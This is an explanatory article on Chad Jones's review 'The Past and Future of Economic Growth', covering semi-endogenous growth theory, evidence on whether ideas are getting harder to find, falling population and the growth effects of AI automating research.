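# Chad Jones's "The Past and Future of Economic Growth" and the automation of ideas by AI

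## The 2021 review and its model of growth from ideas

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), a review article by Charles I. (Chad) Jones, an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business, examines why income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years and whether this can continue. Jones argues that growth comes from new ideas and that ideas come from researchers, so long-run growth is limited by how fast the number of researchers grows. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory because research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model. Most American growth since 1950 came from other sources that must eventually run out, and Jones calculates that growth could then fall to as little as 0.3 percent a year. Giving talented people who never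 had the chance to do research that opportunity, or having machines take over some of the research, might prevent the slowdown.

Jones first presented the material on 17 June 2021 in the Atkinson Memorial Lecture, hosted by Oxford's economics department and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for economists and philosophers. National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 29126 followed in August, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the final version online in April 2022. All three use the same model, but the lecture gave far longer times for an economy to adjust, and the published article adds a caveat about measurement that is not in the working paper. Both points come up below.

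### Why the total stock of ideas matters

The review starts from Paul Romer's observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Romer received the Nobel Prize in 2018 for this work. To make a million workers more productive with computers, a firm must buy a million computers. But once somebody has written the code for a spreadsheet program, a million people can use it at the same time.

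Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* but on the *total* stock of ideas. If a country's population doubles and its stock of computers does not, each worker has half as many computers to work with on average, but every worker can still use the same spreadsheet software.

Romer also concluded from this that increasing returns make a larger economy more productive. A factory owner can double output by building an identical factory across the street, with the same machines, as many workers and the same design. Since doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, doubling them and improving the design as well must more than double it, which is what economists mean by increasing returns.

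### The model, equation by equation

Jones strips the theory down to a few lines. The first gives the output of consumption goods:

Y = A^σ · L_Y

Here A is the stock of ideas and L_Y is the number of people who make goods. The exponent σ (sigma) is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Jones leaves out capital because, following the growth theorist Robert Solow, he thinks it matters little for long-run growth.

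The second line is the idea production function, which gives the rate at which new ideas arrive:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, but if it is lower, the increase is smaller because some of them find the same things. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, where an "idea" means a proportional improvement in productivity. If β is zero, as in Romer's own model, a team of constant size could raise productivity by the same percentage every year. Each gain makes the next one harder if β is above zero. For example, if λ is 1 and productivity doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes 2^β times as many researchers, which is 15 percent more if β is 0.2 and eight times as many if β is 3.

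Two assumptions complete the model. A fixed share s of the population L does research while everyone else makes goods, so R = s·L. The population grows at a constant rate n.

The result takes a few steps. Output per person is A^σ·(1 − s), and since s does not change, income per person grows σ times as fast as the stock of ideas. Now take a balanced growth path, a state in which every quantity grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of A is then constant, so R^λ · A^(−β) must be constant too, and this happens only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. Researchers multiply at the rate n, like everybody else. Hence λn = β × (growth rate of A), and

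long-run growth of income per person = λσn/β = γn

The overall degree of increasing returns is γ (gamma), which equals λσ/β. It rises if ideas are more useful (a higher σ) or there is less duplication (a higher λ), and falls if ideas get harder to find more quickly (a higher β). In the lecture, Jones compared the situation to the Red Queen's in *Through the Looking-Glass*, because research effort has to grow exponentially just to keep productivity growth where it is.

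The research share s no longer appears in the formula, so moving more of a country's people into research does not change its long-run growth rate. The country does grow faster during the transition, and it ends up richer than it would have been. How much richer depends on γ, because income per person is proportional to R^γ. Doubling the number of researchers eventually makes everybody about 26 percent richer if γ is one third, and twice as rich if γ is 1. Jones works with one third, but he told his Oxford audience that rough estimates run from a quarter to 1 or perhaps 2, and that it was "quite remarkable" that economists did not know the value.

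### The assumptions

Jones argues least for the premise that ideas come from people. He writes that more autoworkers make more cars, and more researchers make more ideas. This is hard to dispute as a description of history, but machines able to do research would overturn it. It is also hard to count the people looking for new ideas. Official figures mostly leave out the effort that goes into starting a new firm, and most of the research they do record is in manufacturing, which employs fewer than one in ten American workers.

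In a 1988 model by Robert Lucas, better researchers could substitute for more researchers, because people who spend a constant fraction of their time learning become more skilled at a constant rate without limit. Jones objects that this requires a knife-edge assumption that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital (skill and knowledge) as the neighbours learns twice as much in every hour of school. If that were true, countries with more schooling would grow permanently faster, and growth would have sped up over the twentieth century as schooling lengthened. Neither happened. Labour economists usually estimate that a year of education raises a person's productivity by something like 5 percent. Twenty years of education might double what a researcher can do, but the gain comes only once, and the next generation has to start learning from nothing.

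The same objection applies to Jones's own model, which has a knife-edge assumption that population grows in exact proportion to its size. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, so one can take it as given and ask what it implies for income. He adds that living things, from dividing cells upwards, really do reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable holds for schooling or machines. This is a good defence of the form of the equation, but it gives no reason why the population growth rate, n, should stay above zero. That is a serious weakness in a theory where all long-run growth comes from n.

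The last assumption is that the model applies to the world's technological frontier, not to individual countries. Ideas cross borders, so Luxembourg can use ideas from elsewhere, and the birth rate of Kenya or France does not set that country's growth rate. The model therefore counts researchers anywhere who push the frontier forward. This assumption is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. We can't test it by checking whether countries with faster population growth have faster income growth, and there is only one world to observe.

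### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Everything so far requires β to be above zero, and a good deal of evidence suggests that it is. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis that β is zero. If it were, productivity growth would rise in proportion to research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an "effective number of researchers", and compared it with productivity growth in one field after another.

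Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every two years. That growth rate, 35 percent a year, held steady for about four decades from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that more capital and labour do not explain, has grown at a steady or slightly falling rate.

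With λ taken to be 1, β is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of productivity. For Moore's law, research rose 18-fold over more than four decades, or between 6 and 7 percent a year, while productivity grew 35 percent a year, so β is about 0.2. The number of transistors on a chip doubled some twenty times over that period. β is about 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Bloom and colleagues also looked at cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the accounts of listed companies, and found β above zero in essentially every case. Moore's law is the mildest case on the list, though it is often the example given of ideas getting harder to find.

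Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as "harder". A commentator in *Should-Read*, a column of the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, asked early on why the benchmark should be a constant percentage gain per researcher. The objection has some force for chips. With β at 0.2, each researcher adds more transistors to a chip every year than a predecessor did in the 1970s, and only the percentage gain has shrunk. The objection has less force for the whole economy, because the absolute gain per researcher also shrinks once β exceeds 1. In any case, Jones wants to explain steady growth of 2 percent a year, which is itself a percentage gain.

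Defenders of a zero β could also argue that research spreads over ever more products, so that each product line keeps the same number of researchers and progresses at the same pace. A generation of growth models relies on this idea. To test it, Bloom and colleagues studied single crops and single firms, and there too they found research effort growing faster than its results.

In the published review, Jones adds the caveat that nobody can observe ideas directly, and that TFP growth measures their growth only if σ equals 1. Otherwise, the figure of 3 is an estimate of β divided by σ. This doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, since γ depends only on that ratio (a ratio of 3 gives a γ of one third). But it leaves open why each percentage point of growth takes more research than it used to. Researchers may be finding fewer ideas, or the ideas they find may contribute less to growth.

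The most thorough recent challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025), distinguishes between these two possibilities. It matches patents to confidential Census Bureau records on every private American employer outside farming, from 1977 on. Patents, its measure of ideas, rose by about 50 percent per inflation-adjusted research dollar. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.5 percent in the late 1970s and by 4.6 percent in the 2010s. The link between patents and growth also strengthened. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. But the growth that patenting firms have in common, after accounting for their patents, size and age,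 has declined since the early 1990s.

Fort and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this partly because they focused on listed companies, where patents per research dollar did fall. But listed companies hold a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers' share has fallen from more than 70 percent to about 30 percent.

These findings weaken Jones's case somewhat, but less than the paper's title suggests. Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, whereas β concerns the percentage by which the stock of ideas grows. If β lies between zero and 1, a researcher finds *more* new ideas as the stock grows, yet the percentage gain still falls. A rise in patents per dollar is therefore no evidence against a β of 0.5, though it is hard to reconcile with a β of 3 if one patent is worth as much as another. The rising response of patents to spending within a firm is closer to a measure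 of λ than of β, because the comparison holds the world's stock of ideas fixed. If a larger stock made new ideas harder to find, the effect would appear in the average for each period, where the results are mixed. Only two of 18 versions of the test show a clear downward trend, but one of those is the simplest version, which compares patent grants with research spending.

Fort and colleagues concede that more patents per dollar need not mean that ideas are growing at a faster rate. But they add that the growth rate of the country's total patent stock has risen over the period they study, with large swings over the past century. They also accept that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones could be the ones that are hard to find.

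A second challenge comes from the returns that firms earn on research. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the marginal return to research had doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why, if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for firms, managers have not noticed and cut their budgets. A fair answer is that a 1 percent improvement is worth more each year in a growing economy, so a firm can sensibly spend more to get it. Jones's model therefore predicts that research will rise even as its productivity falls. The doubled returns are harder to reconcile with the model, but Ando and colleagues conclude that innovations now become obsolete faster because rivals overtake them. A firm can profit from a product that mostly replaces a competitor's, while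 adding much less to the economy's stock of useful ideas than its accounts suggest.

So the evidence still supports the claim that growth takes ever more research, but the explanation is in doubt. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, suggests other explanations. These include ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to others, slower growth in the labour supply since the 1970s (which helped reduce the rate at which new firms start), and incumbents using political connections against competitors. If discovery is getting harder, γ is close to a fact of nature. If ideas are just spreading badly, better policy could produce more growth from the same research, and estimates of γ from past data would be too low.

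### How slowly the model adjusts

The formula γn describes the long run, and an economy can spend a long time away from it. Suppose that a country has just raised the share of its people in research, so that ideas grow faster than they can in the long run. The model gives the speed of the return. If g is the current growth rate of ideas and g₁ the long-run rate, g changes by a proportion β·(g₁ − g) each year. The harder ideas get to find, the stronger the pull back. Starting from a rate g₀, the economy covers half the distance in

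ln((g₀ + g₁)/g₀) / (β·g₁) years

Jones sets the long-run rate at 1 percent, roughly the average growth of American TFP over the past half century, and gets these half-lives:

| β | Starting from 2 percent | Starting from 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 (US economy) | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

In the lecture, Jones had given 115 to 144 years for typical values of β, and thousands of years for Moore's law. He inferred from this that the Manhattan Project and the space programme of the 1960s were still affecting growth. The formula does not support those figures, and the papers dropped them. The working paper still referred to "long transition dynamics" when comparing its results with other studies, but the published article omits the word "long". A boost to research fades over centuries only if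 the whole economy resembles the chip industry. If β is 3, growth of ideas that starts at 2 percent falls to 1.5 percent after 14 years, unless the share of people in research keeps rising.

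## Why the review expects growth to slow

If γ is one third and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the formula γn gives long-run growth of 0.3 percent a year. Jones explains the gap between this and the actual 2 percent by breaking past growth down into its sources.

### Where the 2 percent came from

To measure these changes, Jones adds schooling, employment and misallocation to the model. Misallocation means that people and capital are in the wrong jobs or firms, so the economy produces less than it could with the ideas it has. Income per person y is then a product of four terms:

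y = A · M · h · ℓ

A is again the stock of ideas, h is the average worker's skill from schooling, and ℓ is the share of the population in work. M is how efficiently the economy allocates its people and capital, and it equals 1 if nothing is wasted. (Jones's full equation also includes the ratio of capital to output and the share of workers who make goods, but neither has changed enough since 1950 to matter.) Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. The stock of ideas grows at γ times the growth rate of research, which is the growth rate of the labour force plus that of the share of people who do research.

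Americans averaged 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, a gain of slightly under a year per decade. Each year of school raises productivity by 5 to 7 percent, so the gain added about 0.5 points to annual growth. Women's entry into paid work helped raise the employed share of the population from 55 to 62 percent, which added another 0.2 points. That leaves 1.3 points for TFP. Jones attributes 0.3 of these to better allocation and the remaining 1 point to ideas. If γ is one third and the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, that growth explains a third of the point from ideas. For the other two thirds, the research share must have risen by 2 percent a year.

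| Source of growth | Points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| More schooling | 0.5 | Nobody can spend a whole life in school |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 | Gains end once M reaches 1 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Nothing in the model |

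More than 80 percent of past growth came from sources that have a limit, and each adds to growth only while it is rising. Schooling seems to have levelled off already. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s got almost 14, but more recent cohorts have got slightly less. About 85 percent finish high school and a third finish a four-year college, and neither share has changed much since the 1990s.

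The contribution from the rising research share would take longer to disappear because of the slow adjustment described above. If the share stopped rising today and β is 3, growth from ideas would take about 29 years to fall halfway from 1 percent to a third of a percent. Jones also accepts that the share could keep rising for another 50 or even 100 years, so the accounting does not establish when growth would reach its long-run rate.

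### How much weight the 0.3 percent can bear

Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it builds on earlier versions that stop in 2007. The figure for misallocation is the least certain of the five. One study that Jones cites found that declining discrimination against women and Black Americans added 0.3 points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Another found that allocation within manufacturing had worsened, although at least two thirds of that change may be measurement error. Jones "pencils in" 0.3. But an error here would not change the long-run rate, because any growth wrongly credited to allocation would instead count toward the research share, which also has a limit.

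The value of γ matters far more, and Jones assumes it. The accounting has one known number, the 1 percentage point of growth from ideas, and two unknowns, γ and the growth of the research share, so any γ will fit if the research share grew at a suitable rate. Jones takes his value of one third from a 2002 study that used the incomplete official counts of researchers. It is also unclear how many German, Japanese or Chinese researchers to count when explaining American growth.

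Two studies cited in the review estimate γ more directly, using places that suddenly gained people. One uses European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and finds values from 0.7 to 1.3. The other uses the resettlement in West Germany of Germans from the east after the Second World War and finds 0.89. If population grew by 1 percent a year, these estimates would imply long-run growth of between 0.7 and 1.3 percent a year, two to four times Jones's figure.

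Jones doubts that these estimates carry over to a whole economy. When a region gains people and becomes richer, part of the increase in income may come from firms and workers who moved there from other regions. Losses in those regions would offset that part of the increase in the national total.

The growth accounting gives another reason to doubt a high γ. If γ were 1, labour force growth would explain the full percentage point of growth from ideas, and the research share could not have risen since the 1950s. If γ were 1.3, the share would have to have fallen. Official counts show it rising strongly, so a high γ is plausible only if the counts are misleading, perhaps because firms now record kinds of research that people once did unrecorded. Jones concedes that this is possible. But even with a γ of 1.3, growth would eventually fall by a third, from 2 percent to 1.3, so the uncertainty is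 more about how much growth will slow than whether it will.

### Is research already growing more slowly?

Jones also looks for signs that the slowdown has begun, using counts of full-time-equivalent researchers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the United States, the number of researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. For the OECD as a whole, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If these lower rates were permanent, long-run growth in the model would fall by the same proportion, or between 30 and 40 percent.

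Adding China and Russia almost removes the slowdown. Growth was 3.2 percent a year from 1991 to 2003 and 3.0 percent afterwards. Jones sets this result aside because it is unclear how much Chinese research was advancing the frontier and how much was catching up. That was easier to justify in 2022 than it is now. The number of researchers in China more than doubled between 2013 and 2023, to 3.01 million, according to Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026). The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) estimates that China overtook the United States in research spending in 2024, and inventors in China now receive the most international patents in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and semiconductors.

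Newer figures for the rich countries don't show a continued slowdown in the growth of researchers either. The number of American researchers rose by 38.3 percent between 2013 and 2022, about 3.7 percent a year, and the number in the European Union by 47.3 percent between 2014 and 2024, nearly 4 percent a year. OECD figures compiled by the German research institute DZHW begin in 2018, where Jones's series ends, and show the number of American researchers growing by about 5 percent a year up to 2021. Japan is the exception, with an increase of only 5.9 percent in ten years. Productivity growth has also held up so far. The National Science Board reports that American TFP outside farming rose by 8 percent from 2017 to 2024, or 1.1 percent a year, close to its average over the past half century.

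The latest data show some signs of weakness. Research spending in the OECD grew by 2.6 percent after inflation in both 2023 and 2024, but in the European Union it grew by only 0.4 percent in 2024 (OECD 2026). Research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, grows even more slowly whenever skilled wages rise faster than prices. *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year* (Gresser 2026) describes a fall in American research employment in 2025. The number of foreign students in science and engineering at American universities fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, and 46 percent of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the United States come from abroad.

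So Jones's evidence of an early slowdown has not held up well, but his main argument does not depend on it. The number of researchers has risen because a growing share of workers does research, and this is one of the sources of growth that must run out. The OECD (2026) reported in June that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024, which means their share grew roughly 3.5 percent a year. At this pace, one worker in ten would be a researcher in a little over 60 years. The share still has plenty of room to rise, but it cannot keep growing at this rate for centuries.

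### When the population shrinks

The assumption that population grows by 1 percent a year has held up worse than any other part of the calculation. American population growth between 2010 and 2020 was the second-lowest of any decade on record, and the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that it will stop in 2056. Since ideas cross borders, the world's population matters more. The United Nations (2024) expects it to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average of 0.4 percent a year, and then to decline slightly. With a γ of one third, population growth until the peak would add about 0.13 percentage points a year to income growth, and even with a γ of 1 it would add only 0.4.

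The world's population may peak sooner. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that births worldwide had probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant. That level is 2.1 children per woman in rich countries and about 2.2 worldwide, because more children die young in poorer countries. They expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). One reason to take their forecast seriously is that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the United Nations had projected. They also see no reason for a recovery, writing in their abstract that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026).

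Jones works out what happens to ideas if the decline goes on for ever, and calls the result the "empty planet" scenario, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. The idea production function can be rearranged to show that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's research, R^λ. If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage every year, these yearly amounts shrink in the same way, and all of them together add up to a finite sum, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. The stock of ideas therefore approaches a ceiling:

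A* = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀/(λη))^(1/β)

Here A₀ is today's stock of ideas, g₀ is its current growth rate, and η (eta) is the rate at which the number of researchers falls.

Jones gives no numerical example, but suppose that β is 3, λ is 1, ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. The ceiling on the stock of ideas is then 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, times today's stock. All future research adds up to 100 years of research at today's level. With a constant number of researchers, the stock would reach 1.59 times today's level after 100 years and keep growing without a ceiling, though more and more slowly. With the shrinking workforce, the stock never reaches that level, and after 50 years it is growing by less than 0.3 percent a year.

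The stock of ideas would have a ceiling even if ideas were not getting harder to find, the point disputed in the previous section. With β at zero and the other numbers unchanged, the ceiling rises to 2.72 times today's level. The result does require the population to shrink for ever. If it shrank for two centuries and then settled at a lower level, there would be no ceiling, although growth would still fade towards zero. In the model, a small difference in family size therefore determines whether incomes in a rich country keep rising. With an average of 2.2 children they rise for ever, but with 1.9 they stagnate while the population disappears.

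### Unused talent

Even if the population shrinks, the number of researchers need not fall for a long time. The world has fewer than 10 million researchers, or one or two for every thousand people, so there is ample room to add more by what Jones calls "finding new Einsteins".

The largest reserve of potential researchers is in developing countries. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, while China and India each have at least as many. Jones can easily imagine the world's research workforce, R, becoming three or even seven times as large. Since income per person is proportional to R^γ, a γ of one third means that incomes would end up 1.44 or 1.91 times as high. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

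Women are the second reserve. They made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jean-Felix Brouillette, then at Stanford, estimated that removing the barriers they face could raise America's annual growth rate by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century. Children who grow up around inventors are also more likely to become inventors. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this contact, even when they do as well as other children in mathematics at school.

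These gains are large compared with a long-run rate of 0.3 percent, and together they could hide the slowdown for several generations. But like some other sources of growth in the table, they have a limit. Once women have the same chance of doing research as men, or Indians the same chance as Americans, closing the gap can add nothing more. If the research workforce keeps growing by 3 percent a year, it will be seven times as large in about 65 years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the population unless it takes a still larger share of it.

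More talent also doesn't remove the limit on the stock of ideas when the population is shrinking. In the example above, if the workforce suddenly became seven times as large and then declined by 1 percent a year, the final stock of ideas would be 2.80 times today's level instead of 1.59, and progress would still come to a stop. Artificial intelligence, the other force that Jones thinks could prevent the slowdown, is different because the number of machines doing research does not depend on how many children people have.

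## What happens when AI produces the ideas

Jones spent four minutes on AI near the end of the Oxford lecture and about two pages on it in the published review, treating it as a longer-term prospect alongside the search for new talent. Writers on AI have since made it the main scenario. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarised the review in the blog post *One Cold Link*. He quoted Jones's sentence about a singularity but replaced the objections after it with the words "Caveats follow", though he added that none of this is settled science, only what the leading simple models of growth imply.

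### When machines do part of the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), had already worked out the model that the review uses. They started from a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira, who treated production as a set of tasks. People do each task until somebody automates it, and from then on machines do it. Applied to research, this gives

new ideas per year = A^(1−β) · K^α · R^(1−α)

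K is capital, which here means machines of every kind, and α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that machines do. Jones sets λ and σ to 1 for simplicity. When α is zero, this is the same idea production function as before.

The machines have to come from somewhere. The economy invests a constant share of its output, so in the long run capital grows as fast as output. People still make all the goods, and output is A times the number of workers, so capital grows in proportion to A·L. Putting this in place of K and dividing both sides by A gives

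growth rate of A = constant · L / A^(β−α)

On a balanced growth path the left side stays the same, so A^(β−α) must grow exactly as fast as the population. Hence

long-run growth of A = n/(β − α)

Without machines, growth would be n/β. With machines, new ideas raise output, the economy uses some of the extra output to build more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. The formula equals n/β multiplied by 1 + α/β + (α/β)² + …, with one term for each round of this feedback. As α approaches β, each round adds almost as much growth as the one before, and the sum grows without limit.

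Once α reaches β, there is no balanced growth path. Jones writes that the economy then reaches infinite knowledge and income at a finite date. This is slightly too strong, because such a singularity requires α to be above β. When the two are equal, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so it keeps rising but never becomes infinite. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the growth rate takes about 70 years to double.

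### How much automation is enough?

In Jones's numerical example, β is 2/3 and growth explodes once machines do two thirds of the research. But Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the whole economy, and α, the share of research done by machines, cannot exceed 1. With population growth of 1 percent, automating every research task would then raise the growth of ideas only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. People would still make the goods that pay for the machines, and each doubling of productivity would still take eight times as much research.

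These machines also would not keep the stock of ideas growing indefinitely in an economy whose population is shrinking, because fewer workers make fewer goods, which pay for fewer machines. In the earlier example, where the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas levelled off at 1.59 times today's. If machines did all the research but a shrinking population made the goods, it would level off at about 1.73 times today's, starting from the same growth rate.

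The picture changes if machines also make goods. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the exact condition for a singularity when both kinds of work are partly automated. Call the share of goods tasks done by machines x. One percent more ideas eventually leads to 1/(1 − x) percent more capital, because machines now help to make machines. One percent more capital eventually leads to α/β percent more ideas. If the product of the two is above 1, each round of the feedback is larger than the one before, and growth explodes. With σ at 1, the condition is

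α > β · (1 − x)

If machines do the same share of tasks in both kinds of work, that share must exceed β/(1 + β), which is 40 percent when β is 2/3 and 75 percent when β is 3. The table shows the long-run growth of income per person that these formulas imply, in percent a year, when the population grows by 1 percent a year. Apart from the threshold of two thirds, the figures are not in Jones's papers.

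| Share of tasks done by machines | Research only, β = 2/3 | Research only, β = 3 | Research and goods, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2/3 | Keeps rising | 0.43 | 3 |
| 3/4 | Singularity | 0.44 | Keeps rising |
| All | Singularity | 0.50 | Singularity |

So if β is 3, automating research is not enough for explosive growth, and automating the work in factories, offices and hospitals matters at least as much. In a survey of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

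### Full automation and the last idea

Jones also considers machines that can replace people in every task, in research and in making goods. Output is then A·K, so twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Even with a fixed stock of ideas, capital could grow at a constant rate without any growth in the number of workers. But more machines also find more ideas, and more ideas make capital grow faster. Growth explodes however large β is, because research effort can now grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

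Infinite income requires an endless supply of better ideas. If there is a best possible technology, the machines reach it at a finite date and A stops at its maximum. Capital and output can keep growing, but at a constant rate that depends on how much the economy saves. Jones writes that this sounds like the plot of a science fiction novel, in which machines discover everything and then fill the universe with copies of themselves. But if people are still needed for some of the work in producing goods, income per person stops growing once the ideas run out, because adding machines alone cannot raise it forever.

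### A century of automated research

Jones's main objection to his own model is that scientists have long automated parts of their work with microscopes, computers, DNA sequencers and the internet, yet American growth has not risen. He concedes that growth might have fallen without these tools, but takes the record as a sign that the model is incomplete. Zeira's original model, which covers the production of goods, has the same problem. In it, automation raises growth and capital owners' share of income, but both were fairly steady for most of the twentieth century.

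One possible answer, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones, so the automated share of tasks does not rise. Aghion and colleagues suggest instead that the tasks left to people are essential and limit how much the automated tasks can add to output.

A simpler answer is that α may still be small. If research markets are competitive, α in this model equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that equipment and software make up about 4 percent of research spending at American universities. The share is about 6 percent in science and engineering, and only 15 percent even in physics and materials science. If α had risen from zero to 0.2 over the past century, a β of 3 would imply that long-run growth rose from 0.33 to 0.36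 percent, a change too small to notice. With a β of 2/3, growth would have risen from 1.5 to 2.1 percent. The steady growth of the past century is therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do, but it is evidence against a low β combined with much past automation.

Besiroglu and colleagues asked whether deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, makes research depend more on machines. They studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, comparing each model's performance with the computing power used and the skill of its researchers. They estimate that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering are now. If deep learning spread throughout American research, they calculate, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it has on average over the past 70 years.

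That is a large effect for something well short of full automation, but it depends on β. Besiroglu and colleagues assume the equivalent of a β of 1/2 when they illustrate how capital-intensive research raises growth. With that β, Jones's formula gives growth 1.8 times as fast when α rises fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25, which is close to their result. With a β of 3, growth would be only 7 percent faster, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. The evidence also comes from two computer-vision tasks, where most of the work runs on computers anyway, so it may not apply to drug trials or aircraft design.

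### Forecasts of explosive growth

The review cites a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, as evidence that many AI experts take full automation seriously. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that growth accelerated for most of history because more output fed more people, who found more ideas. This feedback stopped around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can do people's work would restart it, because an economy can always turn extra output into more machines. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that Davidson saw a 30 percent chance of world output growing by more than 30 percent a year at some point this century, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

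Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold of 30 percent growth a year and give three arguments that growth could reach it, one of which is Jones's feedback between output and ideas. They add that explosive growth doesn't require machines to be able to expand production without limit. If scarce land or energy meant that doubling the number of machines raised output by only a little over 60 percent, fully automated research would still make growth explode, even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

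Another argument doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If software could make that hardware as productive as an average American worker, an economy that saved 20 percent of its income, as Western countries have in the past, could add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. The calculation assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency, which is the hard part. Finally, they argue that automating a large share of work within a few years would squeeze a one-off rise in output into a short period, so growth could be explosive for a while even if it later slowed.

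They then examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of things like land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and a preference for goods and services provided by people. They take regulation seriously but doubt that it could hold AI back for long without lasting worldwide cooperation. They argue that many of the other objections lack numbers. Someone who says that energy or land will limit growth should also say whether the limit applies at 5 percent a year or at 50. This is a reasonable demand, though they admit that their own case relies on models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

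More recent work considers the narrower possibility that AI first automates AI research. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that this would be enough to start a rapid acceleration. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that a co-founder of Anthropic gives a 60 percent chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of that year. Both companies have a commercial interest in these forecasts.

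*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces Jones's single idea production function with a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better software speeds up chip design, for instance, and better chips speed up research elsewhere. Growth explodes if these links, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

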